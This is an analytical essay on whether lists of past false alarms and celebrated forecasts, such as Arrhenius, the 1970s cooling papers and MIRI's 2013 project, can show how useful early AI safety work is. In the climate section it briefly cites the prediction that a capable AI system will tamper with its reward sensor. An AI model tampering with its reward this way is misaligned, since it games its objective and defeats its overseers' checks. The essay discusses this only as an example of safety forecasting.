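The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took roughly this view in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which compared the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. He granted that fire can do great damage but said it was also a foundation of civilisation. "Just because premodern man freaked out like this doesn't mean we have to," he wrote.

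The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave more examples in a public debate that year. "Socrates was against writing, he thought people are going to lose their memory," he said. He also mentioned the Catholic Church's opposition to printing and an old belief that passengers would not be able to breathe on a train going 50 km/h. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, objected that AI is different because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier, and he recommended a website that collects old newspaper clippings of mistaken predictions about technology.

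Put simply, the argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

Critics reply that fire, writing, printing, trains and computers are still in use. When a technology proves as dangerous as people feared, they tend to give it up, as they did with passenger airships and some pesticides, and nobody later cites it as an unfounded fear. If the examples include only technologies that turned out to be safe, they show only that people overestimated the dangers of safe technologies. To apply that to AI, LeCun would have to assume that AI is safe, which is the point in dispute.

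This is a good reply, but how much it matters depends on how many technologies are missing from the list. Suppose people warned about 100 technologies and 80 were safe. If all the safe ones are still in use, along with one in twenty of the dangerous ones, then 80 of the 81 survivors are safe. Someone who looked only at the survivors would think 99% of the warnings were mistaken, when the true figure is 80%. If only 20 of the 100 were safe, the survivors would be those 20 and 4 dangerous technologies, so 83% of the warnings would still look mistaken, when the true figure is 20%. LeCun's examples are consistent with either case, so the critics have shown that his evidence is weak without showing that past warnings were usually right.

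The reply also depends on the assumption that people abandon technologies because they are dangerous, but often they don't. Cars kill enormous numbers of people and remain in use because they are so useful. If dangerous technologies survived as often as safe ones, looking only at survivors would cause no bias. A more basic problem with the newspaper clippings is that someone collected them because the predictions were wrong.

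Some of the fears on these lists were justified. The Church worried that printing would cost it control of doctrine, and the Reformation then spread largely through print. The investor Sarah Guo has said that everything from trains to electricity was once "considered the end of the world", but nobody seems to have made a serious case that trains or electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors suspected that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, which was a false alarm about a much smaller danger. The fear of electricity in New York was reasonable, because overhead wires had killed several people. After passers-by saw the lineman John Feeks die in 1889, the public demanded that the companies bury the wires.

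A better argument for optimism is that people have usually made dangerous technologies safe by trial and error. Engineers learned from engines that caught fire, for example. On this view, many of the old warnings were correct, and the harm stayed small because people acted on them, as programmers arguably did with the year 2000 problem. But that is a reason to do safety work, and it supports waiting only if people can learn from the first serious failure, as they can when a rocket misses the Moon.

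### The 88 alleged false alarms

The most systematic check on claims of false alarm comes from environmental and health regulation. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings of real dangers. Its editors had also invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013. They built on a 2007 journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner).

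Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and on journal articles where neither had reviewed the question.

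Only four cases passed: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the regulation of saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The harm was mainly economic, but the swine flu measures also caused some deaths.

The audit found that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases. One was acid rain, which critics had dismissed as little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage but that acid deposition had harmed sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevations. In another third, including brain cancer from mobile phones, the evidence was still too uncertain to judge. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation, cases in which critics had considered only one of several possible harms, or regulations that reduced one risk while creating another.

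Hansen and Tickner concluded that regulatory false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. The statistician Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected to the criteria in the journal article. He thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea, but complained that the article had labelled highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he said, it had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of cause. He argued that an audit using such criteria could miss actual false alarms.

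The audit also finds fewer false alarms because it counts only those that led to regulation. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is one of the clearest false alarms, but the audit excluded it because no regulator had acted on it. That exclusion makes sense in a study of overregulation, but a study of how often people raise false alarms would have to include the case.

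The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on how the undecided cases are counted. The four false alarms are under 5% of all 88 cases, but about 12% if the count includes only them and the 29 or so cases that the audit judged real. If all the undecided cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to more than 30, even without counting the vaccine scare.

The audit is most useful as a test of the lists that critics of regulation compile. It found that many cases the critics treated as settled false alarms were real risks or open questions. But it can't show how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about warnings rather than from a list of warnings. Their list was unlikely to include warnings that everybody now accepts, or false alarms that nobody had complained about. The comparison with missed dangers has a similar flaw, because the cases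 in the 2001 volume were chosen for being missed dangers.

### Why neither argument gives a rate

A funder with a reliable false-alarm rate still wouldn't know how often early work is wasted, because work on a real danger can fail. If half of all warnings were justified, and a quarter of early efforts on real dangers proved useful, one effort in eight would be useful. The stories about fire and trains concern the share of warnings that are justified, and the ram concerns the share of efforts on real dangers that prove useful. Neither set of examples comes from a list compiled without regard to outcome, so they can't be used to estimate either share.

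## The case that remembered examples cannot be counted

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked on risks from advanced AI, thought that people would learn almost nothing from counting past successes and failures together. Such a count might seem fairer than letting defenders of early work cite successes and sceptics cite failures. In July 2013, in his introduction to *Can we know what to do about AI?* on the forum LessWrong, Jonah Sinick posted a list that could have been used for this count and asked readers for more cases. Shulman gave his view in the most popular reply.

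### The July 2013 exchange

The emails published as *Can we know what to do about AI?* show that the project began as a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had asked how anyone could act on worries about AI, given how little people knew about it. Luke Muehlhauser wanted to make that objection as strong as possible before answering it. He and Sinick brainstormed cases of people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction:

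| Date | Entry on the list |
|---|---|
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius's prediction of climate change |
| about 1935 | Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep his patent secret from Germany |
| 1950–1980 | Efforts to win the Cold War decades later, such as more education for gifted children |
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about AI |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth*, a book on unchecked population and economic growth, and the activity around it |
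| 1975 | The Rasmussen study of reactor safety |
| 1975 | The Asilomar conference, which set safety guidelines for recombinant DNA |
| 1978 | China's one-child policy |
| 1980 | A policy think tank the Ford Foundation set up in India, which helped the country recover from its 1991 financial crisis |
| undated | Possible long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies |
| undated | Long-term computer security research |

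Shulman objected that many of these examples were known "because of their prescience or impact". He wrote that the ratio of success to failure was therefore "almost meaningless", although systematic differences between the successes and failures could be interesting. He later added that he wasn't accusing Sinick of planning to treat the cases as independent of outcome, only pointing out that nobody could. Sinick replied that "meaningless" seemed too strong, because it assumed a very strong selection effect, and asked what effect Shulman had in mind. He said that in any case they were not simply counting and were already looking at the differences.

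They disagreed only about the size of the bias. Sinick offered no evidence that it was weak, and Shulman never answered his question. Sinick was right that a biased ratio can still be informative. If someone showed that people are at most twice as likely to remember a useful effort as a useless one, the true odds of success would be at least half the remembered odds. But nobody had shown such a limit, so in practice Shulman was right.

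The discussion of *Can we know what to do about AI?* also contains some evidence that the selection was strong. The Ford Foundation's entry already mentioned its good outcome. When a commenter suggested asteroid tracking, Sinick hesitated, partly because nobody yet knew its impact. When the same commenter suggested the eugenics movement, he asked whether it had had any impact. Considering impact is natural when looking for instructive cases, but it favours efforts with visible results.

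Other commenters more openly chose examples for their outcomes. One offered the billions of dollars that Albania spent on "useless bunkers" in case of an invasion. Another proposed Constantine's choice of Constantinople as his capital, because it may be the most successful case of someone deliberately improving the distant future. A ratio based on these suggestions would largely depend on who happened to reply.

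Eleven cases would be too few even if nobody had chosen them by outcome. If six of eleven randomly chosen efforts succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 23% to 83%. Counting successes also requires a clear verdict on each case. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a later attempt to learn from past forecasts, found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge for accuracy.

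Shulman and Sinick agreed that comparing successes with failures might be worthwhile. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) therefore asked how effective planning for distant events is and which factors predict its success. The answer could have affected what MIRI did. Muehlhauser thought that if highly targeted work rarely succeeds so far in advance, the alternative might be broad work, such as improving the institutions that will handle future crises.

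Selecting cases by their outcome can distort comparisons as well as counts, even though a comparison doesn't require a base rate. Social scientists have argued for decades about how serious the distortion is.

### Labour repression and economic growth

A researcher who studies only the fastest-growing countries can find what they have in common, but not whether slow-growing countries have it too. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, pointed out that such a researcher has only half the information needed to explain fast growth. She then re-tested several well-known arguments in political science on wider sets of cases.

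One of these arguments concerned Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled workers. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps a country grow. Some thought it attracted foreign investors, and others thought exporters needed cheap, disciplined workers.

Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions could organise and strike freely, to 4, where unions were illegal, strikes never happened or violence against workers was very severe. She based the scores on US government human rights reports and compared them with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Among countries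 at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1%.

The specialists on East Asia chose their cases by region, which in effect selected for fast growth, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Someone who looks for precedents only in nuclear physics, because its history is well documented, may have the same problem. Historians documented the field so thoroughly largely because it produced the bomb.

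Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba took a harder line in their 1994 book *Designing Social Inquiry*. They wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes" of an outcome without looking at cases that turned out differently. Their advice on studies in which every case has the same outcome was "avoid them!", though later in the book they allowed that such a study could be a useful first step.

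Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agreed that selection bias is common and potentially serious, but thought this advice went too far. They also doubted that selection bias explained what Geddes had found. Keeping only cases with high outcomes normally makes a cause look weaker, because a case with little of the cause can reach the top group only if something else raised its outcome. In their hypothetical example, each extra point on the cause goes with 0.77 extra points on the outcome across all cases, but only 0.18 among the cases with the highest outcomes. Geddes found a stronger relationship among the fast growers, which is the opposite of what selection bias should produce.

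Collier and Mahoney suspected that the difference came from Geddes's choice of comparison. Her test on the more advanced countries left out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, although part of the theory covered exporters at any level of development. If the East Asian test had left them out too, its strong result would have depended on a single country. They also thought that intense labour mobilisation had earlier helped cause the crisis behind the slow growth in Chile and Argentina, which Geddes had scored as repressive and slow-growing. With both points taken into account, they expected the wider comparison to show a substantial link between repression and growth. Geddes had written that such a simple test could not disprove the theory.

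Geddes used nine Latin American countries to test Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help to set off revolutions. She found seven defeats in war with no revolution in the next twenty years, and only one that fitted the theory. Collier and Mahoney replied that Skocpol had limited her theory to states that had never been colonies, which ruled out all nine. Researchers still need contrasting cases, but Geddes's example is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, and the dispute shows how hard it is to decide which cases belong in the comparison.

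The 2013 list has a similar problem. It includes both China's one-child policy, which the government could enforce, and the efforts of Szilárd, who could only try to persuade his colleagues. Including both adds variety, but the factors that decide whether a state succeeds may be irrelevant to a lone scientist.

Research on military deterrence is perhaps the closest parallel to safety work, because deterrence also succeeds when nothing happens. According to Collier and Mahoney, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that case studies of deterrence dealt almost entirely with crises in which it had already failed. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who wrote one of the main studies, replied that they wanted to explain how failures differ from one another. Collier and Mahoney accepted this defence, but noticed that George and Smoke sometimes also used their failures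 to test whether deterrence theory was right, which is impossible with failures alone.

### How forgotten failures flatter bold work

Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, has shown how forgotten failures can make a bad strategy look good. He told Krakovsky (2004), who wrote about his research for Stanford's business school, that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities.

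Companies that fail tend to disappear, along with the information about what they did. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* shows that risky practices can therefore seem to improve performance among the survivors even if they make no difference overall. We could easily make the same mistake about Szilárd's persistence despite his colleagues' doubts.

In an invented example, funders support 100 bold efforts and 100 cautious ones. Of the bold efforts, 20 yield 3 units of benefit each and 80 yield nothing, so the average is 0.6. Every cautious effort yields 1 unit. If people forget the efforts that yielded nothing, the only bold efforts they remember are the 20 that yielded 3 units each. Bold work then looks three times as good as cautious work, although its average benefit is 40% lower.

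People would not have to forget all the failures to make this mistake. If they remember $m$ of the 80, the average yield of the bold efforts they know of is

$$\frac{60}{20+m}$$

This stays above 1 until $m$ reaches 40, so bold work looks better as long as people remember fewer than half of its failures.

The example doesn't show that bold work is a bad bet, since bold work would have been the better choice if each success had yielded more than 5 units. Defenders of early AI safety work generally think its benefits could be enormous. But to judge whether the benefits are large enough, a funder needs to know what share of bold efforts fail, which is what people have forgotten.

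Adding famous failures to the list may not correct survivorship bias. Suppose half of all efforts succeed, whether bold or cautious, and that people remember every success. They also remember every bold failure, because it makes a good story, but only one in ten cautious failures. Of the efforts they remember, 50% of the bold ones and 91% of the cautious ones succeeded. Caution seems to nearly double the chance of success, although it makes no difference.

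The comparison that interested Shulman and Sinick can still be valid if the recall ratio is the same for bold and cautious work. Memory then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in both groups, so their relative odds remain accurate. Shulman was therefore consistent in rejecting the count while staying interested in the differences. But each comparison needs an argument that the recall ratios are equal, and this seems unlikely for boldness, since bold efforts attract attention.

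This problem also affects professional researchers. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, noted that studies of organisations concentrate on practices that spread widely, because those leave more data. A study of past safety measures would probably also find far more records of the ones that caught on.

### What selected cases can still show

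A selected case can refute a general claim no matter how common such cases are. Szilárd's case refutes the claim that early preparation never helps. A single success achieved without knowing how the technology would work would refute the claim that useful preparation requires that knowledge. A failure can refute a supposed guarantee. Niels Bohr argued his position to both Roosevelt and Churchill without success, so access to leaders does not guarantee influence.

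Shulman's objection doesn't undermine the use of a case as a counterexample, but the case has to be true, and the story of the horse-manure conference probably isn't. A counterexample also doesn't refute sceptics who claim only that early work is seldom useful.

Selected cases are also useful for finding out how something happened. Geddes considered them ideal for this and for suggesting new theories, though not for testing those theories. Collier and Mahoney added that when people know little about a subject, a close study of one or two cases may teach them more than a shallow study of many. For example, the detailed history of the secrecy campaign shows that Szilárd's colleagues came to support it as war approached, which a table of successes and failures would not show.

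However, studying an unusual case closely does not make it typical. Collier and Mahoney warn that researchers who study extreme cases tend to find complicated explanations and then wrongly apply them to ordinary cases. Szilárd's plan may have needed a war to succeed, but that doesn't mean early work in general needs an emergency.

Knowing how a case ended can also bias close study of it. Denrell observed that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was much the same. Gaps in the record make this worse because the researcher has to fill them with assumptions, so what close study can show about a mechanism is limited by the quality of the documents. In the discussion of *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, Sinick admitted that one of his criticisms of Wiener, probably that Wiener hadn't tried hard enough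 to understand other people's views, came mainly from a general belief that people don't do this. A commenter objected that the point of the exercise was to gather evidence.

A more ambitious use is to test a theory where it seems least likely to hold. Political scientists call this a least-likely case and associate it with Harry Eckstein. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) describes his work on choosing cases as pioneering. If a theory holds in such a case, it probably holds in easier conditions too. Szilárd seems to fit because he was a refugee with little influence, he didn't know the mechanism, and leading physicists thought his idea unworkable. If he could prepare usefully, perhaps better-placed people can as well.

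This use is the most vulnerable to Shulman's objection. Suppose 50 people attempt something very difficult, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, so someone who looks for a success against the odds will probably find one, even if the theory behind these efforts is worthless. Similarly, a sceptic could cite a failure that had everything in its favour, such as the naval ram.

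For the test to mean much, the researcher has to choose the case for its difficulty before finding out how it ended. Collier and Mahoney similarly suggest that anyone interested in extreme cases select on a suspected cause instead of the outcome. Someone studying early work could choose efforts that began at least twenty years ahead, or before anyone knew the mechanism, and only then look up what became of them. Even a few cases chosen this way would be a fairer test than a longer list of famous ones, though they would still leave out any effort that left no record.

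## Climate science as the favoured success, and the work it leaves out

Climate science looks like the precedent that defenders of early AI safety work need. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature, and the planet has since warmed as the gas built up. Jonah Sinick doubted most of the cases he checked for MIRI, but in *Can we know what to do about AI?* he called this one a "striking example" of someone being right about a controversial matter many decades ahead. Temperature records also provide a clear test of Arrhenius's work, which few early efforts ever get.

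Climate science came up again in an argument about longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. A blogger, vmasrani, had attacked longtermism using the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is shaped by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict. Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute replied that astronomers and climatologists make some successful long-range predictions. He thought climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, vmasrani answered that climate predictions rest on physical laws, which always hold, while predictions about AI rest on trends, which can stop.

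That is a real difference, but climate forecasters need trends too. To predict how warm 2100 will be, they have to guess how much fuel people will burn. They can use physics to predict about how much the temperature will rise if carbon dioxide rises by a given amount. Popper's argument allows conditional predictions like this, and some early AI safety work consists of them, such as the claim that a capable enough system will tamper with its reward sensor if it can. Daniel's comparison therefore depends on whether such claims rest on anything as well established as the physics of heat radiation. Arrhenius's work is a good test of how useful a well-founded conditional prediction is, because his law has lasted even though the trend he projected was badly wrong.

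### The law that lasted

Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages, which members of the Stockholm Physics Society had been arguing about. He thought that a fall in carbon dioxide, then known as carbonic acid, might have caused them. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground*, he wrote that he would not otherwise have undertaken "these tedious calculations". *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) cites an estimate that there were at least 10,000 of them.

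Arrhenius needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb the heat that the ground gives off, and nobody could measure that in a laboratory. He used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the moon. This heat passes through more air when the moon is low, so comparing measurements taken at different angles showed how much the two gases absorb. Arrhenius then calculated, by region and season, how much the ground would warm if carbon dioxide increased. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so he recalculated the warming to include that effect.

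He found that multiplying the carbon dioxide by 1.5 warms the Earth by about 3.4°C, and that a second step of the same size would need a level nearly midway between 2 and 2.5 times the original. That fits a simple rule, since 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If $x$ is the level of carbon dioxide relative to 1896, the rule is

$$\Delta T \approx 3.4 \times \frac{\ln x}{\ln 1.5}$$

Under Arrhenius's rule, multiplying the amount of carbon dioxide by a given factor raises the temperature by the same number of degrees each time. Arrhenius warned that the rule held only over the range he had investigated, and that his figures for larger increases were extrapolations. The rule held up anyway, and MIRI notes that scientists still use the same equation.

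The size of the effect has held up less well. The rule gives 5.8°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, while an American expert panel in 1979 estimated 1.5°C to 4.5°C. In their draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon credited Arrhenius with getting within 2°C, which is true of the 1896 paper only if the real figure is near the top of the panel's range. The claim is easier to defend if they meant a popular lecture he gave the same year, in which he seems to have expected 3–4°C.

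Arrhenius's record on the ice ages themselves is mixed. He enjoyed refuting James Croll, who thought that changes in the Earth's orbit had caused them. Croll's version was wrong because it had one hemisphere freezing while the other was mild. But Milutin Milankovitch later built on it, and by the late 1970s most scientists accepted that changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt set the timing of the ice ages. Carbon dioxide turned out to amplify the cooling.

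### The pace, and the warmer sky

Arrhenius's famous paper does not predict that burning coal will warm the planet. Its passage on coal is a translation from his colleague Arvid Högbom, who estimated that the world burned 500 million tons a year, enough to raise the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth. Högbom thought this roughly balanced what rock weathering removes, and he expected it to be temporary.

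Arrhenius made his forecast in the popular lecture. He calculated that the oceans would absorb five-sixths of any carbon dioxide that people added, so the level in the air would take 3,000 years to double, instead of the 500 it would take without oceans. (Crawford swaps these two figures, but oceans that absorb the gas must slow its rise.) At that pace, carbon dioxide would have risen by about 4% between 1896 and today, but it has risen by more than 40%.

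He welcomed the prospect. Crawford quotes his hope that our descendants would "live under a warmer sky" and connects it with the optimism about progress that he shared with many people of his time. His two mistakes may be related. A few degrees of warming would be much easier to live with over 3,000 years than over two centuries, so a better forecast of emissions might have changed his mind about the effects.

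### Why hardly anyone believed him

Arrhenius did not persuade even his own society. Högbom, who had first supported the idea, was arguing by May 1895 that the ice ages came from a shift in the position of the poles. After a few inconclusive discussions, the members moved on to other subjects. Crawford found only one recorded immediate reaction to the paper, from the Chicago geologist Thomas Chamberlin, who said he had had the same idea but hadn't wanted to express it publicly.

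The most damaging critic was Knut Ångström, a physicist at Uppsala. He attacked both Langley's data and Arrhenius's use of them, and concluded that more carbon dioxide would not change the climate. His main argument was that the gas already absorbs nearly all the heat it can. This argument fails because the Earth loses heat to space from high, thin air, where extra carbon dioxide still makes a difference, but that took decades to become clear.

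Sinick had the impression that Arrhenius was a much more accomplished scientist than Ångström, and thought this was a reason to discount Ångström's criticism heavily, though he had not looked into it further. But Ångström was an expert on measuring the sun's spectrum, which was closer to the point in dispute than chemistry, where Arrhenius had made his name. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius*, Arrhenius considered his climate work a hobby. Langley had also warned that he was not absolutely sure of any conclusion from his measurements. A careful outsider in 1901 could reasonably have sided with Ångström.

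Another objection was that the oceans would soak up whatever people emitted. Sinick wondered whether scientists had good reasons to believe this. Whatever their reasons, they had no good way to check, because nobody could measure carbon dioxide in the air reliably enough to see a trend. In 1957 Charles David Keeling began measuring it in Antarctica and on a Hawaiian volcano, away from local sources of the gas. By 1965 his data showed a clear rise, much faster than Arrhenius had expected.

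Crawford describes interest in Arrhenius's model as minimal for the first half of the twentieth century. Interest revived in the 1970s, when people already worried about warming went looking for its history. NASA Earth Observatory calls his work a catalyst for later researchers, which may be true of some of them. But if scientists mostly rediscovered him after becoming concerned for other reasons, his counterfactual impact was small. Högbom had pointed to coal as a source of carbon dioxide before Arrhenius did, and Arrhenius credited him, yet Högbom was almost entirely forgotten.

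### Would acting on the prediction have done harm?

In its published summary of Sinick's findings, MIRI concluded that if people had taken Arrhenius seriously and burned fossil fuels faster for humanitarian reasons, the effects would probably have been negative. Sinick was more hesitant in the emails, where he called the sign of the prediction's expected value "ambiguous", but he still thought the case should make people less confident that predicting the far future is useful.

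However, Arrhenius never advised anyone to burn more coal. Few people would probably have done so for his reasons, since they burned coal for heat and power, and a milder climate in 3,000 years would have been a weak extra incentive. Governments or scientists who took him seriously would more likely have tested the theory, which might have exposed his error about the pace sooner. How much sooner is unclear, because accurate measurements had to wait for better instruments.

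A weaker version of Sinick's point still holds. Arrhenius had the physics roughly right, but anyone who accepted his whole account would have thought the warming was good news. Defenders can cite him as a success only at prediction, because his prediction apparently led to no useful action and he gave the wrong advice about whether to worry.

### Counting the papers of 1965 to 1979

Sceptics also use climate science as a precedent. They say that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming, so the present consensus on warming may be just as wrong. If that were true, the field that defenders like to cite would have an embarrassing false alarm in its past. Unlike most stories about early work, this one can be checked against a searchable record of the period.

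Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, searched that record for terms such as "global warming", "global cooling" and "global temperature", using the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and JSTOR, a large collection of scholarly journals. They then followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the field, which made their list more complete but harder to reproduce exactly. They kept papers about the climate over the next few decades to a century, left out conference proceedings, and added a few prestigious reports that may not have been peer reviewed.

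| Papers, 1965–1979 | Number | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing to cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Pointing to warming | 44 | 2,043 |

The neutral group included papers that projected no change, discussed warming and cooling without choosing between them, or called the question too uncertain. In a separate 1977 survey, 24 leading climatologists leaned as a group towards slight warming.

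The result surprised even Peterson and his colleagues, who did the counting. He told Science News, in *Cooling climate ‘consensus’ of 1970s never was*, that sceptics had repeated their story so often that the team "misremembered the tenor of the times". If professionals who lived through a debate can misjudge its balance, a general impression of how early work has turned out is unreliable too.

The count also allows a rough estimate of the distortion. Warming papers outnumbered cooling papers 44 to 7, so a person would recall more cooling papers only if they were more than about six times as likely to remember any given cooling paper as any given warming paper. Most people were probably remembering magazine articles instead. *Newsweek* ran a story on the cooling world in 1975, after some unusually severe winters, and politicians were still quoting it decades later.

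Most of the cooling papers were not mistakes. Several estimated how much industrial dust and haze would cool the planet, and such particles do cool it. The best-known, by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider in 1971, found that a fourfold increase in these particles could be enough to trigger an ice age. Critics found errors, and Schneider helped correct the estimate. By 1978 James Hansen's group had tested a model against the cooling that followed a 1963 volcanic eruption in Bali, and concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger effect. Peterson and colleagues judged that only two of the 71 papers got the direction of an effect wrong, one cooling paper and one warming paper.

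That is not a success rate of 97%, because many of the papers estimated a single influence on the climate and forecast nothing, and a paper can have the right sign without being useful. The 71 papers are a proper denominator for describing what climate scientists were publishing, but calculating a base rate of usefulness would require finding out what each paper changed.

### How the 2020 test chose its models

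*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 old projections with the warming that followed. The results strongly support the case for long-range forecasting, so it matters how the 17 were chosen.

Hausfather and colleagues searched the literature from before the early 1990s for papers that projected global temperature for at least two dates and gave the future carbon dioxide levels on which the projection was based. They found 11 papers with 14 projections. For later years, they took the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They left the fourth report, from 2007, out of the main analysis because too little time had passed to judge it.

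None of these conditions depends on whether a projection came true, so they do not *select on the outcome*. Rasool and Schneider's paper was included despite its reputation because it met them. Peterson and colleagues counted only eight citations by 1983 for J. S. Sawyer's 1972 paper, which made the most accurate of the early projections, and 306 for a famous 1967 paper by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald. A list of celebrated papers would probably have missed Sawyer. But RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, called his accuracy "somewhat fortuitous", so singling him out now as a visionary would be selecting on the outcome.

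The conditions exclude any paper that estimated only the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, without dates, such as Arrhenius's, the 1967 paper and the 1979 expert panel's report. They also exclude forecasts of rainfall or sea level that came without a temperature series, and any model that its builders abandoned before publishing a projection. After the early 1990s, a model's results had to appear in the IPCC's main text to count.

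The 17 projections are also closer to a handful of independent efforts than to 17 separate ones. Five of the first 14 come from two papers by Hansen's group, and most of the early ones took their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases from models like Manabe and Wetherald's. If that shared estimate had been badly wrong, many of the projections would have failed together.

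The rule was fair within climate modelling, but people who cite the test in arguments about early work chose that field because it did well. Even with a perfect score, we would not know how many other fields tried to predict decades ahead and failed.

### Efforts that dropped out of view

MIRI's 2013 summary of Sinick's project names several famous environmental works from before 1975, including the work of Arrhenius, *The Limits to Growth* and *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides. The summary omits at least three efforts by other people who were preparing for changes in the atmosphere in the same years as the early modellers.

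Research on supersonic airliners is one example of the work left out. Around 1970 planners expected large fleets of them, and scientists studied whether the exhaust would damage the ozone layer or alter the climate. Congress stopped funding the American airliner in 1971, and only a few Concordes and Soviet planes ever carried passengers. Because the large fleets never flew, the studies' predictions could not be compared with an outcome. Peterson and colleagues left such papers out of their count because there was no clear expectation that the fleets were imminent. The warnings may have been more useful than anything Arrhenius wrote if they helped turn people against the planes, but they changed nothing if cost and noise alone would have stopped the planes. In either case, few people now have a reason to mention them.

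Some people also considered changing the climate on purpose. The 1975 *Newsweek* story mentioned a proposal to spread black soot over the Arctic ice cap so that it would absorb more sunlight and offset the cooling. The idea disappeared because the concern shifted from cooling to warming, which the soot would have made worse. It would be a stronger example for Sinick's argument than Arrhenius, who welcomed a warmer climate but had no plan to bring one about. But the proposal's supporters made no lasting discovery that would lead anyone to look them up.

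Schneider's book *The Genesis Strategy* (1976) is left out for a different reason. Many people then feared that bad weather would cause food shortages, and nobody could be sure which way the climate would go. Schneider predicted neither warming nor cooling, and argued for policies that would cope with any change. This is close to the broad preparation that Muehlhauser considered as an alternative to highly targeted work on AI. Such advice is nearly impossible to vindicate, because it makes no forecast that can be checked against what happened. The test of old projections includes Schneider's 1971 paper, which critics of climate science still bring up, but no count of who was right includes his more cautious advice.

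## How the framing of a case decides whether it counts as useful

People who judge Stephen Schneider by his 1971 paper and people who judge him by *The Genesis Strategy* can reach opposite verdicts even if both have the facts right. They differ in their *framing of the case*, which is the choice of what counts as the effort, what its aim was, when to judge it and how to measure success. Even a perfectly fair list of past efforts would not give a success rate until someone had made these choices. Anyone who makes them after learning how a case ended can often get the verdict they wanted.

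### The choices behind a verdict

Whether a case counts as useful can depend on whether the case is a paper, a person's career or a whole field. Suppose each paper in a field has a 5% chance of proving useful, independently of the others. About 40% of researchers who write ten papers each will then have a useful one, and a field of 100 papers will almost certainly contain at least one. So a defender who cites the field and a sceptic who cites a typical paper can both be right. But a funder who counts a whole field as a success also has to count the cost of the whole field, which is far more than the cost of one paper.

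An effort can also miss its stated aim and still do some good, as the Rasmussen study did by pioneering a method that outlasted its predictions. Crediting side benefits is reasonable if side harms count as well. But almost every large effort has some side benefit, so if all of them were credited, almost no large effort would count as a failure.

The date of the evaluation matters because benefits can arrive late. A think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India is an extreme example. According to MIRI, Lant Pritchett told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, until people it had influenced helped India recover from the 1991 economic crisis. An evaluator in 1990 would have called the money wasted. Jonah Sinick could not find anyone to confirm the story, so it is better used as an illustration than as evidence.

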